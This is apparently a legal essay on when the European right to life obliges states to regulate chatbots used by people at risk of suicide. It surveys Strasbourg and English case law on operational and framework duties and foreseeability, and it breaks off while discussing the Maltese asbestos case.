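# When states must regulate chatbots to protect people at risk of suicide: foreseeability under the European right to life

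## What the right to life asks of a state, and where chatbots come in

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty in which 46 European states commit to securing basic rights for everyone within their jurisdiction. Article 2 protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court") decides whether a state has complied with it, and has long interpreted it as a duty to prevent some deaths as well as a ban on causing them. A newer question is whether states must therefore regulate chatbots, the AI systems that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language, because some people at risk of suicide confide in them. The answer depends on foreseeability, because a state is responsible only for dangers that its authorities knew or ought to have known about at the time.

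### How a complaint reaches Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints only against states, not against private people or companies. Its *Notes for filling in the application form* (2022) list the other conditions. The alleged breach must affect the applicant personally, though after a death the Court lets close relatives apply. The applicant must already have taken the same complaint through the national courts, up to the highest one, and must apply to the Court within four months of the final national ruling. The Court declares more than 90% of the applications it examines inadmissible.

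A family that blames the state for a death involving a chatbot would therefore have to go to the national courts first and complain there about the state's own conduct, such as a regulator ignoring warnings or a law leaving out a whole class of product.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Your application to the ECHR* explains that a single judge rejects clearly inadmissible applications, a committee of three judges handles repetitive ones, and a Chamber of seven takes the rest. The Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears a few cases that raise a serious question about what the Convention means. If the Court finds a violation, it may award compensation, but it cannot set aside a national court's decision. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe (the organisation behind the Convention), then monitors whether the state complies. According to the Court's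 *Annual Report 2025*, 31,800 new applications arrived that year, and 53,450 cases were pending before its 46 judges.

### From a ban on killing to a duty to protect

Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It then forbids intentional killing, with an exception for the death penalty that later treaties have left with almost no effect. A second paragraph lists the few situations in which lethal force may be lawful, such as defending someone from violence.

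The drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights, working just after the Second World War, wanted to prevent governments from misusing their power. *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2023) describes how the European Court of Human Rights went further, one case at a time. In 1968, in a dispute over the language of schooling in Belgium, the Court accepted that a state might have to take active steps to secure a right, a duty lawyers call a positive obligation. In 1985, in *X and Y v. the Netherlands*, it extended the idea to relations between private people.

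The judges gave several reasons for the move. Article 1 obliges states to secure the rights in the Convention, not only to respect them. The Court also wants rights to be "practical and effective", and a right to life that gave no protection against violent neighbours or careless employers would not meet that standard. Article 2 needed less reinterpretation than most provisions, because its first sentence already requires the law to protect the right to life.

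Stoyanova accepts this development but worries that a right that once restrained the state can also justify its intervention, and that a government that tries to prevent every harm will end up intruding on the people it protects. The Court has also limited the state's duty, holding many times that Article 2 does not guarantee anyone absolute security in any activity that might endanger life.

### Three duties

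The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the staff who support its judges, organizes the Court's case law on the right to life in its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The guide does not bind the judges, but it is the most convenient overview of their decisions. Three duties matter here.

Under the framework duty, a state must have laws, supervision and enforcement that protect life from the dangers of a kind of activity, whoever the victim may be. For example, a state must make rules that require both public and private hospitals to protect their patients' lives, and it must ensure that the rules work in practice. The Court does not review the rules in the abstract, so the applicant must show that a gap in them harmed the patient. Where a state has made adequate provision for professional standards, one doctor's error of judgement is not enough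 to put the state in breach.

Under the operational duty, the authorities must take preventive measures when they know, or ought to know, that the life of a person or group is in danger. In *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a woman's estranged husband harassed her for nine months before he killed her. The authorities responded immediately to only one of her complaints and never properly assessed the danger she was in. The Court held that a proper assessment would have revealed a real and immediate risk to her life, and that the authorities could then have acted to avert it. The operational duty requires reasonable efforts, so a state may comply even if the person dies.

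Finally, the state must investigate deaths. The Court first formulated this duty in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The judges reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would achieve little without a procedure for reviewing what the agents had done. The Court has since extended the duty to suspicious deaths that involved no official, including some suicides. When negligence is suspected, the state must at least have an independent judicial system that can establish the facts, hold those at fault to account and provide redress.

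A state's duty to protect life can arise in settings as ordinary as a railway crossing. In November 2016 a train killed a ten-year-old boy near Irpin station in Ukraine, at an unofficial pedestrian crossing that local people had used for many years. According to Matrix Chambers' *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had not taken reasonable measures against a danger they knew about. It also found the investigation "so flagrantly deficient" that it suggested either manifest incompetence or sabotage.

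The framework and operational duties depend on different kinds of knowledge. The operational duty applies when officials knew, or should have known, that an identified person's life was at real and immediate risk, a test that goes back to *Osman v. the United Kingdom*, a 1998 case about police protection. The framework duty depends on knowledge about an activity and how it can kill, because measures such as hospital regulations protect patients unknown to officials. Fulfilling the duty to investigate can provide either kind of knowledge. Reading a dead person's conversations with a chatbot during an inquiry is one of the few ways a government can find out what the product did.

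### The state's responsibility and the company's liability

Positive obligations under Article 2 apply to any activity, public or private, in which the right to life may be at stake. When a private party causes harm, Stoyanova explains, the state breaches the Convention through an omission of its own that has some link to that harm, such as a missing law or an inspection that never took place. The private party's acts do not become acts of the state. FIDH's *The European Court of Human Rights*, a guide by an international federation of human rights groups, uses the legal term "horizontal effect" for the Convention's application to private conduct.

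National courts decide the company's liability separately, under different rules. In the European Union, one route is the Product Liability Directive, which legislators extended to software and AI in 2024. *Sue the Chatbot*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes an imaginary user, Alex, whose harmful thoughts a chatbot encouraged. A court may order the company to share technical information and, in a complex case, may require it to prove that it is not liable. Even so, Alex could struggle to prove what caused the harm.

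A claim against a chatbot company does not settle a claim against the state, or vice versa. In cases about dangerous activities, the Court has held that a state is responsible for harm that results from insufficient regulation or control, but not for harm caused by one individual's negligence. A company could therefore owe a family damages even if the state had done all that Article 2 required. The state could also breach Article 2 without the company owing damages, if national law were so weak that the company had broken no rule. The two claims are still connected, because a law that lets families sue is one way a state can protect life.

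### Why people in distress confide in chatbots

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next words. Users write or speak to it and get a fluent reply within seconds, at any hour and on almost any subject. Some chatbots are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, some are companions that act as a friend or partner, and others are specialised health apps. The Council of Europe's *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting at which experts saw different problems in each type and noted that companion apps largely operate outside any dedicated regulatory framework.

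People often tell these systems private things. Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026) surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden in January 2026. The share who had used AI tools to talk about intimate or personal subjects was 48% in France, 54% in Sweden, 62% in Ireland and 63% in Germany. Among French respondents whose score on a seven-question screening test pointed to a possible anxiety disorder, it was 68%. That group found it easier to discuss their problems with an AI tool (58%) than with friends (55%) or parents (36%).

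The survey also asked French users why they confided in AI. Half (51%) said that it is always available, and 40% that it is easier than talking to a real person. Some 36% wanted to feel listened to without judgement, and 35% used it to talk about things they tell nobody. Other reasons were the cost of a psychologist (19%) and not daring to see one (16%).

Adults show a similar pattern. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, asked people about five complaints, including insomnia, nervousness and depression. Of those who reported four or five, 17% used AI for emotional support, compared with 6% of those who reported none. Of the people who used AI this way, 40% said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else.

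None of these figures measures suicidal thinking, and a screening score is not a diagnosis. Surveys of this type also cannot show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier. That second limit matters less to a government deciding whether to act than to a psychologist, because either way the users who confide most include many who are unwell. In Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), Ludwig Franke Föyen, a psychologist at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, also worried that companies design general-purpose systems for engagement and that their goals may not match the needs of mental health care. Families have begun to sue, including the parents in Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026).

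### The company sees the conversation and the state does not

When someone types a suicidal thought into a chatbot, the company that runs it stores the message and can scan it for signs of danger. Police officers, doctors and regulators learn of it only if the user, a relative or the company tells them. Yet the legal test depends on what the authorities knew. In a prison this is seldom hard to establish, because the state has custody of the prisoner and keeps the medical file.

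The "ought to have known" standard eases the problem, because authorities cannot escape responsibility by failing to look, but it leaves open how hard they must look. A government could learn of every crisis by reading everyone's conversations, but this would interfere with private life and correspondence, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. It is a concrete example of the intrusion that worries Stoyanova. Information about the product is more promising, particularly how often users in crisis turn to it and how it answers them. A regulator can collect this from company statistics, complaints, inquests and tests without reading any named person's chats.

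No Strasbourg judgment concerns a death that involved a chatbot. In December 2025 a contributor to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) observed that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology was about AI as such. Almost all the cases in the Registry's overview of suicide cases, *Article 2 Suicide* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), concern deaths in custody, military service and psychiatric care. The gap is not surprising, because cases take years to reach judgment. The judgment on the boy's death at Irpin came nearly ten years after he died.

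Applying Article 2 to chatbots requires an analogy, and the choice of analogy strongly affects whether the state is responsible. If the user is compared to a prisoner at risk of suicide, the state will nearly always escape responsibility, because no official knew that the person was in danger. Comparing the user to a hospital patient makes it harder for the state to escape responsibility, because it must have working rules for hospitals in place before anyone knows which patients will need them.

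## The duty to protect a person known to be at risk of suicide, 1998 to 2026

The European Court of Human Rights developed the operational duty in a case about a schoolteacher who shot members of two families, and later applied the same test to people who were a danger to themselves. Nearly every case since has depended on what officials knew about one person and how recently they had learned it.

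### Osman v. the United Kingdom

In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), Paget-Lewis photographed the boy, gave him money and followed one of Ahmet's friends home. In April 1987 he changed his name to include "Ahmet" and "Osman". By then graffiti about Ahmet and this friend had appeared around the school, and somebody had stolen the two boys' files from the office. The school and the police met five times between March and May. A psychiatrist who saw Paget-Lewis three times found personality problems but no mental illness, and the education authority later let him teach at other schools.

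Vandals attacked the Osmans' home and car repeatedly that year. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying Ahmet's friend, and the van's driver told the police that Paget-Lewis had talked of "doing life" within a few months. Officers went to arrest him for criminal damage, but he was not at home. They listed him on the national police computer but did little else to trace him. On 7 March 1988 he shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet, then wounded the deputy headmaster and killed the deputy headmaster's son.

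Ahmet and his mother sued the police for negligence, but the English Court of Appeal stopped the case before trial, holding that public policy protected the police from negligence claims over how they investigate crime. The family then relied on the right to life before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The government accepted that a state might have to protect one person from another, but argued that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard would breach that duty. The Court rejected this standard as too rigid.

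The judges then set the test that courts still use. An applicant must show that the authorities knew or ought to have known at the time of a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of one or more identified people from someone else's criminal acts. The applicant must also show that the authorities failed to take reasonable measures within their powers that could have avoided the risk.

The Court also said that the duty must not put "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because policing is difficult, people behave unpredictably, and the authorities have to set priorities with the resources they have. The police must also respect a suspect's rights, including liberty and privacy, while protecting a possible victim.

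The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim on the facts. The Court accepted that the headmaster had told the police about the attachment, the graffiti, the stolen files and the change of name. But nobody had suggested in the spring of 1987 that Ahmet's life was in danger. A psychiatrist had seen no sign of mental illness or violence in Paget-Lewis, and the judges thought it unreasonable to expect the police to see one. None of the vandalism threatened anyone's life, and no evidence tied Paget-Lewis to it. His remarks about a coming crime were cryptic, and the most specific of them seemed to concern the deputy headmaster. The family could not identify "any decisive stage" at which the police should have recognised a risk to their lives. The Court also doubted that searching Paget-Lewis's home or seeking to detain him in a hospital would have stopped him.

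### What an applicant has to prove

Authorities *know* of a risk if somebody tells them about it or they discover it themselves. They *ought to have known* of it if they would have discovered it by doing their job properly. A lack of records does not protect them, since in Osman the Court treated the police as knowing information that officers had not written down and in some cases did not remember. Judges assess what the authorities knew or ought to have known at the time, and try to ignore what happened next. Lawyers call this the rule against hindsight, and it matters a great deal after a suicide, when almost any earlier remark can look like a warning.

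English judges have gone further than Strasbourg in defining the kind of risk that triggers the duty. The High Court ruling in *Dr Visalakshmi Suresh & Ors v General Medical Council* (Pilgerstorfer, 2025) quotes a formula that the House of Lords used in 2007, under which a risk is real if there is objective evidence of it and immediate if it is "present and continuing". A risk can therefore be immediate for weeks. Strasbourg has been less consistent, and in 2021 it adapted the word "immediate" to domestic violence in *Kurt v. Austria*.

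The risk must also concern an identified person or group. In *Gardner* (2022), a case about Covid-19 in English care homes, the High Court found no Strasbourg judgment that extended the operational duty to a group as broad as all elderly residents. If the victims could not have been identified in advance, families have to rely on a different duty, as the families in *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020) did after a school shooting.

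An applicant need only show that a reasonable measure had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that it would have saved the person. But the measure must be within the authority's existing powers. An official with no legal power over a product can hardly breach the operational duty by failing to restrict it, and a complaint that Parliament should have granted the power belongs under the framework duty.

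### From attackers to self-harm

In *Keenan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights extended the *Osman* test to a prisoner who took his own life. Mark Keenan was serving a short sentence at Exeter prison. Staff knew that he had a history of mental illness and had threatened to harm himself, and they watched him more closely when he did so. On 14 May 1993 the prison punished him for an assault with a week in segregation and 28 extra days in prison, which delayed his release from 23 May to 20 June. He killed himself on 15 May.

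The Court accepted that the risk to Keenan was real and that the prison knew of it. But the danger rose and fell, staff had responded when he showed signs of distress, and nothing on the day he died should have alerted them. His mother therefore could not show that the prison should have foreseen his death that day, and the Court found no breach of Article 2. It did find a breach of Article 3, which forbids inhuman and degrading treatment, because the prison knew enough about his illness to owe him better care. The summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database lists poor medical records, a lack of effective monitoring and a failure to follow the visiting psychiatrist's suggestions.

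In *Renolde v. France* (2008) the Court held that France had breached Article 2, the claim on which Keenan's mother had failed. Joselito Renolde, a prisoner, tried to kill himself in July 2000 and killed himself 18 days later. According to Ismayilova (2025), in *Hasani v. Sweden*, a commentary on a more recent judgment, the authorities had known since the first attempt that he had acute psychotic disorders that could lead to self-harm. The prison still put him in a punishment cell and gave him his medication without checking that he took it. The overview of suicide cases by the Court's Registry describes this as the first substantive violation in detention, meaning a breach of the duty to protect life rather than the duty to investigate.

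The two cases differ partly in how recent the clear warning was and partly in how staff responded to it. Renolde had recently made an unmistakable suicide attempt, and the prison then made his situation worse. Keenan's prison had also punished him, but the judges gave it credit for its earlier responses.

*Mikayil Mammadov v. Azerbaijan* (2009) concerned a suicide outside custody. Police were evicting a family from a building it occupied without permission when a woman threatened to take her own life and then did so. The Court held that officials who witness such a threat, particularly one that their own actions have provoked, must treat it as an imminent risk to life even if they did not expect it. Authorities can therefore learn of a risk within minutes and without any medical file. The Court still found no breach of the duty to protect her, though it did fault the investigation. As Ismayilova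 notes, the officers could not reasonably have predicted such an extreme response to an eviction, and there had been no earlier sign of a mental health problem.

Article 2 can apply even when the person at risk survives. In *Jeanty v. Belgium* (2020), a prisoner survived several suicide attempts without serious injury. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2, the Court examined his complaint because his actions had put his life at real and imminent risk, but it found no violation of Article 2.

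### A voluntary patient and a number for the risk

In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the duty to protect extended to voluntary patients, who, unlike prisoners, can in principle leave. Melanie Rabone, aged 24, entered a hospital near Manchester as a voluntary patient in April 2005 after a suicide attempt. On 19 April a doctor let her go home for two days, although her parents had said they were worried. She took her own life the following day.

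The hospital trust admitted negligence. Rabone's parents sued for breach of Article 2 under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce Convention rights in British courts. The trust argued that the operational duty covered detained patients but not voluntary ones. The Supreme Court disagreed because Rabone had gone into hospital because she was at risk, and the staff had taken responsibility for her and could have used their legal powers to keep her there if she had insisted on leaving.

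Expert evidence put her risk of suicide at about 5% when she left the hospital, rising to 10% on 20 April and 20% on 21 April. The judges held that the risk was real, because it was significant and not remote or fanciful, and immediate, because it was present and continuing. Even on the highest estimate she was much more likely to survive than to die, so a court that follows Rabone does not need to find that suicide was probable. The figures are less useful as a general threshold, because they describe one patient whom psychiatrists could assess from her records, and the judges did not set a minimum percentage.

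Lord Dyson, who gave the main judgment, also looked for what the Strasbourg cases had in common, since the Court had never stated when the duty arises. Pilgerstorfer quotes the features he found. The clearest is that the state has assumed responsibility for somebody's safety, usually by exercising control over them. Another is the person's vulnerability, which can be enough without control. In *Z v. the United Kingdom* (2001), a local authority failed to protect children it knew were at risk of abuse at home. Lord Dyson also considered whether the danger was an ordinary one that people in that position should expect. A soldier on a parachute exercise accepts some risk of death, and that risk alone does not create the operational duty.

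He warned that these features were not a sure guide to cases the Strasbourg Court had not yet considered, though he thought it was tending to expand the duty.

### Personal autonomy and the open ward

Confining a patient may be the easiest way to prevent their suicide, but the Court has been careful not to require it. *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011) concerned a man with a serious mental disorder who wanted to end his life and objected that Swiss law required a medical prescription for the means to do so. The Court recognised that deciding how and when to die can fall within the right to private life, if the person can decide freely. It also held that Article 2 obliges the authorities to prevent a suicide where the person has not decided freely and with a full understanding of what is involved. The Court ruled for Switzerland because a prescription requirement helps to protect people from hasty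 decisions and abuse.

The state's duty depends partly on the person's state of mind, which officials often cannot see. A person in an acute crisis may express a firm wish to die and feel differently a day later.

In *Hiller v. Austria* (2016), a Vienna hospital had allowed an involuntary patient with schizophrenia to walk in its grounds because his condition had improved. He left and took his own life. The Court found no violation. It gave weight to international standards that favour the greatest possible freedom for people with mental disabilities, and confining him more than his condition required would have risked infringing his rights.

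The judges were more divided over *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal*. A.J., as the Court called him, had a long history of mental illness and had tried to kill himself a few weeks before his death. He was a voluntary patient in a psychiatric hospital when he left the grounds without permission and took his life in April 2000. In 2017, a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Portugal had breached its duty to protect him. The Grand Chamber reversed that finding in 2019, but agreed that the later court proceedings had fallen short of what Article 2 requires.

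The Grand Chamber listed five factors that help to show whether officials should have recognised a real and immediate risk of suicide:

- a history of mental health problems;
- the gravity of the mental condition;
- previous attempts at suicide or self-harm;
- suicidal thoughts or threats;
- signs of physical or mental distress.

The judgment also confirmed that the operational duty covers voluntary patients, though Strasbourg Observers (2019), an academic blog, notes that judges may examine the treatment of detained patients more strictly. The majority accepted the Portuguese courts' conclusion that there had been too little evidence of suicidal intent to call for extra precautions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Voluntary psychiatric patients, suicide and the duty to protect* quotes the majority's view that care should take place in the least restrictive environment possible.

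The list did not specify how many factors are enough. A critic in the New Law Journal (2019) objected that every factor on it applied to A.J., and two judges dissented. The majority treated the list as a guide to what officials should consider. They gave the greatest weight to how A.J. had seemed in the days before he died, a period for which the record showed fewer signs of risk.

In *Haugen v. Norway* (2024), the Court found against the state over the suicide of a man in pre-trial detention. He had a diagnosed mental disorder and had repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts. The authorities transferred him from a psychiatric hospital to an ordinary prison unit, where he no longer had extra care and supervision, and he took his life two days later. The Court criticised the lack of a risk assessment and the poor coordination of his medical care. The state already had all the information it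 needed in its own files, and it controlled where he was held.

### Hasani v. Sweden and the last days

*Hasani v. Sweden* (2025) is the closest the European Court of Human Rights has come to deciding what the state owes a person who is well known to officials but not in their custody. A.H., an orphan from Afghanistan who was losing his sight, arrived in Sweden in 2015 with his younger brother. When he turned 18, the municipality ended his placement with a foster family. In February 2017 the Migration Agency learned that he had responded by trying to take his own life. The agency found him a room at its reception unit and arranged for home care staff to visit five times a day.

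At his asylum interview in April, A.H. said that he would kill himself within a year whether or not Sweden granted him asylum, and he spoke of suicide again in June. Staff at his next accommodation reported his suicidal thoughts to the agency, and in July one of them physically stopped an attempt. In August he moved to a different home to be nearer his brother, which pleased him. The new home offered care around the clock but had no staff with psychiatric expertise. On 18 September an official told him that the agency had rejected his claim and ordered his deportation. He took his own life two days later.

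Four of the seven judges found no violation. They agreed that A.H. had been "particularly vulnerable" and that his mental health problems appeared to have been rather serious. They also held that a duty to prevent self-harm can arise outside custody, military service and hospital, and that the authorities knew far more about him than they would about most residents. The claim failed because the majority did not find that the risk to his life had been immediate. The relevant time was "the days preceding" his death, and they found no sign of distress in the month after his move. At the meeting on 18 September he had said he intended to appeal. No doctor or psychologist had thought he needed medication, admission to hospital or compulsory care, and since he was an adult, he had to consent to any other help.

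The three dissenting judges thought that the agency should have assessed his mental state before giving him the news, and offered him psychological and legal support when delivering it. These modest measures would not have restricted his freedom. The dissent seems to me stronger on this point, because the majority's appeal to personal autonomy explains why Sweden could not force treatment on him, but not why nobody offered it.

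The finding that he showed no distress also rests on little evidence. Neither side gave the Court any report from his last accommodation or minutes of the meeting on 18 September, so the majority inferred that he was calm largely from the lack of evidence that he was not.

Ismayilova objects to the short time frame itself. She argues that suicidal states often last a long time and fluctuate, so a quiet month is weak evidence that the danger has passed. She prefers the English reading, under which an immediate risk is one that is present and continuing. She cites *Mahmut Kaya v. Turkey* (2000), in which the Court held that Turkey should have recognised a lasting threat to a doctor known for treating members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, even though thousands of others may have been in similar danger. She fears that states will now escape responsibility whenever a threat is chronic.

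A reasonable answer to her is that if an old threat were always enough, officials would have to treat everyone who had ever spoken of suicide as in imminent danger, with no clear end point. But this answer has less force for the two days after a meeting that the agency knew would distress him. It is also hard to reconcile with Haugen, where the lack of a risk assessment counted against Norway. Here the majority only noted "with concern" that Sweden seemed to have no guidelines for giving bad news to suicidal asylum seekers. The most obvious difference between the cases is that Norway was holding the man in a cell.

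### A regulator and a doctor under investigation

Sridharan Suresh, an anaesthetist in England, took his own life on 2 May 2018, the day he learned that the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, was investigating an allegation against him. The allegation never led to a prosecution. His family argued that the GMC should have known that doctors under investigation face a higher risk of suicide, and anaesthetists a higher risk than other doctors. They also said it should have asked his employer how he was coping.

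Pilgerstorfer struck out the claim in April 2025. He held that sending a doctor a letter gave the GMC no meaningful control over the doctor and no responsibility for his welfare, and that an investigation was not an exceptional danger of the kind Lord Dyson had described. He accepted that a doctor in this position is vulnerable, but found that this did not outweigh the other factors.

The judge also held that the family would have lost even if the duty had applied. General facts about doctors could show that suicide was foreseeable, but not that a particular doctor was at real and immediate risk. The family relied on a letter in which the GMC's chief executive had acknowledged "the real and immediate risk to life for any doctor subject to investigation". The judge replied that this could not be true of every doctor in the legal sense, and that the GMC had repeated the wording of a letter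 from the British Medical Association. Asking the employer would not have changed the result, because it would have revealed that Suresh was upset, under stress and sleeping badly, which corresponds to only one of the five Strasbourg factors.

UK Human Rights Blog's *The Article 2 Operational Duty and Regulatory Investigations* (January 2026) concluded that the GMC would owe no operational duty when sending such a letter, even if it knew of a real and immediate risk to the doctor. It expected the same to hold for other professional regulators. This conclusion follows from the judge's first ground, though he did not have to consider a regulator that had been explicitly warned.

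The family's appeal concerned negligence. Capsticks' *Suresh v GMC* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in July 2026, mainly because a duty to the doctor could conflict with the GMC's statutory task of protecting the public. The UK Supreme Court's *Suresh and others (Appellants) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2026) records that on 29 October the justices refused permission for a further appeal.

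Like the GMC, a regulator responsible for chatbots would know about a group and not about each person in it. A published estimate of the proportion of users who are suicidal would probably not establish an operational duty, just as the figures about anaesthetists did not. But the conflict of interest that troubled the Court of Appeal would be much weaker if Parliament had created the regulator to protect those users.

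### Control or vulnerability

The Registry's overview, last updated in February 2025, lists 35 key cases. Sixteen arose in prison or police custody, thirteen in military service, three in psychiatric care and only three elsewhere. These last three concerned the eviction in Azerbaijan, a man in Georgia who died the day after the police questioned him, and a father in Slovakia who killed his two children and himself. Among them, the Court found a breach of the duty to protect life only in the Slovak case, and that breach concerned the children. None of the three psychiatric cases ended with a finding that the state should have prevented the suicide.

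Control is the simplest explanation for this pattern. A prison or an army cuts people off from family and other sources of help, so it is fair to make the state responsible for providing that help instead. The burden is also manageable, because staff know who is in their care and can act at once. In *Gardner*, Lord Justice Bean concluded that the duty generally requires an assumption of responsibility. He allowed exceptions for specific threats to life that the authorities knew about, such as violent attackers and man-made or natural hazards.

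The duty has spread beyond people in confinement to abused children and voluntary patients because they are vulnerable. The dissenting judges in Hasani went furthest, calling the lack of exclusive control irrelevant to whether Sweden should have taken basic precautions. But no applicant in the suicide cases on the Registry's list has won on vulnerability alone. This may be partly because authorities that control a person also know more about them, which makes it hard to tell whether the Court is relying on control or knowledge.

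Somebody who confides in a chatbot at home is not under the control of the authorities, however vulnerable they are. The operational duty could still arise if the authorities were warned about that person, for example if a company told the police that a named user had described a plan to die that evening. The police would then have the kind of knowledge that decided these cases. They could meet the duty by visiting, calling a relative or arranging urgent medical help, and would not necessarily have to detain an adult who refused it. Without such a warning, a family would have to show that the authorities ought to have known about that user, and nothing in these cases suggests that the state must read private conversations to find out.

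## Duties to protect the public from dangerous activities, 1998 to 2020

The framework duty under Article 2 depends on what officials knew about an activity, not what they knew about a particular person. A family may therefore have a claim even without evidence that anyone had warned the authorities about their relative. The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty in cases about nuclear tests, a rubbish tip, asbestos and guns. In most of them, officials had never heard of the victims. The judges had to decide when a government should have recognised a danger and how much it then had to do.

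### Nuclear tests and the records of the time

In June 1998, a few months before *Osman*, the Court ruled on a complaint by a woman whose father had served on Christmas Island in the Pacific during British nuclear tests in the 1950s. She developed leukaemia in about 1970, as a small child. According to the judgment on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, she had chemotherapy until she was ten. In December 1992 she learned of a veterans' association report pointing to high rates of cancer among the children of men who had served there. She argued that the government should have warned her parents and monitored her health.

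In *L.C.B. v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the state had done all it could be required to do to stop the applicant's life being "avoidably put at risk", a phrase quoted in the case summary *LCB v United Kingdom*. Britain would have had to act on its own initiative only if it had seemed likely at the time that her father's exposure to radiation during nuclear tests endangered her health. The court found that nobody could know whether he had received a dangerous dose, but records from the time of the tests indicated that radiation had not reached dangerous levels where ordinary servicemen were stationed. The judges were also not satisfied that a father's exposure could cause leukaemia in a child conceived later. They did not think that officials in the late 1960s should have acted on an unproven link, and they found no violation.

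The veterans' report could not help her because it appeared more than twenty years after the time when a warning might have made a difference. The later cases were harder because experts had already described the danger, but the government said it had not known about it.

### The explosion at Ümraniye

In the early 1970s the city of Istanbul began dumping household waste on a slope in the district of Ümraniye. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away, but over the next two decades people built a slum around the tip without permission. Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve relatives.

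The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) records who knew what and when. In April 1991 Ümraniye's district council, which was preparing to sue the city council for damages, asked a court to appoint experts to inspect a rubbish tip. On 7 May the experts reported that no wall or fence separated the waste from homes 50 metres away, and that the tip had no system for collecting methane, a gas that rotting waste produces and that can explode when it mixes with air. "May God preserve us, as the damage could be very substantial," they wrote.

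The four councils that used the tip received the report on 27 May. The regional governor heard of it on 7 June and the Prime Minister's Environment Office on 18 June. The Environment Office urged the local authorities to fix the problems. Three of the councils instead asked a court to set the report aside, then let the case lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye applied for the tip's temporary closure, but the city council opposed him. Ümraniye finally announced that dumping would end on 15 May 1993, but the methane exploded on 28 April. The waste buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

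The Grand Chamber rejected Turkey's argument that the danger had not been immediate and that slums and waste were matters of long-term policy. It found that the risk of an explosion had existed well before the experts described it and could only have grown while the tip operated unchanged. The judges thought it impossible that the departments running the tip had not known about methane, since Turkish regulations dealt with it specifically. The authorities knew of the danger by 27 May 1991 at the latest, when the councils received the report. From then on they had to protect "a number of persons living near" the tip, and the Court did not ask whether anyone could have identified them individually in advance.

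On this reasoning, a danger can be immediate for nearly two years. In the suicide cases, the judges looked for signs of crisis in a person's last days or weeks, because a person's state of mind can improve as well as deteriorate. A rubbish tip without gas extraction stays dangerous until somebody installs an extraction system. A product defect is more like the tip, since it remains until the manufacturer corrects it, whatever the user's state of mind.

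The government also blamed the residents for settling illegally beside a rubbish tip. The Court answered that the authorities had tolerated the settlement for years, taxed its inhabitants and supplied them with public services. It accepted that governments have limited money and must set priorities, but found that a gas-extraction system would not have diverted excessive resources and that Turkey's regulations already required one.

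Turkey had also breached its duty to investigate. The only penalties were suspended fines of about €9.70 each, imposed on two mayors for negligence in office. The criminal proceedings never addressed whether the mayors were responsible for the deaths.

### What the rules must cover

The Grand Chamber used the case to set out what a state must do about a dangerous activity. Its regulations must fit the special features of the activity and the level of risk to life, and they must cover:

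- licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision;
- practical measures that everyone involved must take to protect people at risk;
- the public's right to information about the danger;
- procedures for finding faults in the process and errors by those responsible, at every level.

Turkey had rules for both waste sites and slums, but the Court called its framework defective because the tip had opened and operated in breach of the technical standards, and there was no coherent system of supervision to make anyone correct the breaches. Turkey had also not shown that it told the residents about the danger. The Court added that information alone would not have been enough without practical measures.

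The Court has applied these standards to waste sites, workplace asbestos and firearms, among other things. It has not decided whether they apply to running a chatbot. Article 2 requires a legal framework for any activity that may threaten life, whether or not it is classified as dangerous by nature. If it is, the rules must be more specific and the investigation after a death more rigorous. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), the Grand Chamber left open whether driving a car is a particularly dangerous activity.

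### Asbestos and the medical journals

The authorities in Öneryıldız had the expert report, but in the case against Malta the judges had no such document and used published science to determine what the government should have known.

Mr Attard worked at Malta's state-owned ship repair yard from 1959 to 1974. He died in 2006, aged 61, of mesothelioma, a rare cancer linked to asbestos. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the government said that the dangers of asbestos had come to international attention only in the late 1970s and that it had passed protective laws from 1987. If the government was right, his family had no case, because he had left the yard years earlier.

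The government could point out that the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, did not adopt its asbestos recommendation and convention until 1986. The judges did not treat that date as decisive, because such texts come after long negotiations among governments, employers and unions, some of whom had an economic interest in denying the harm. Only 35 countries had ratified the convention, but this did not show that the dangers were still unknown in the rest.

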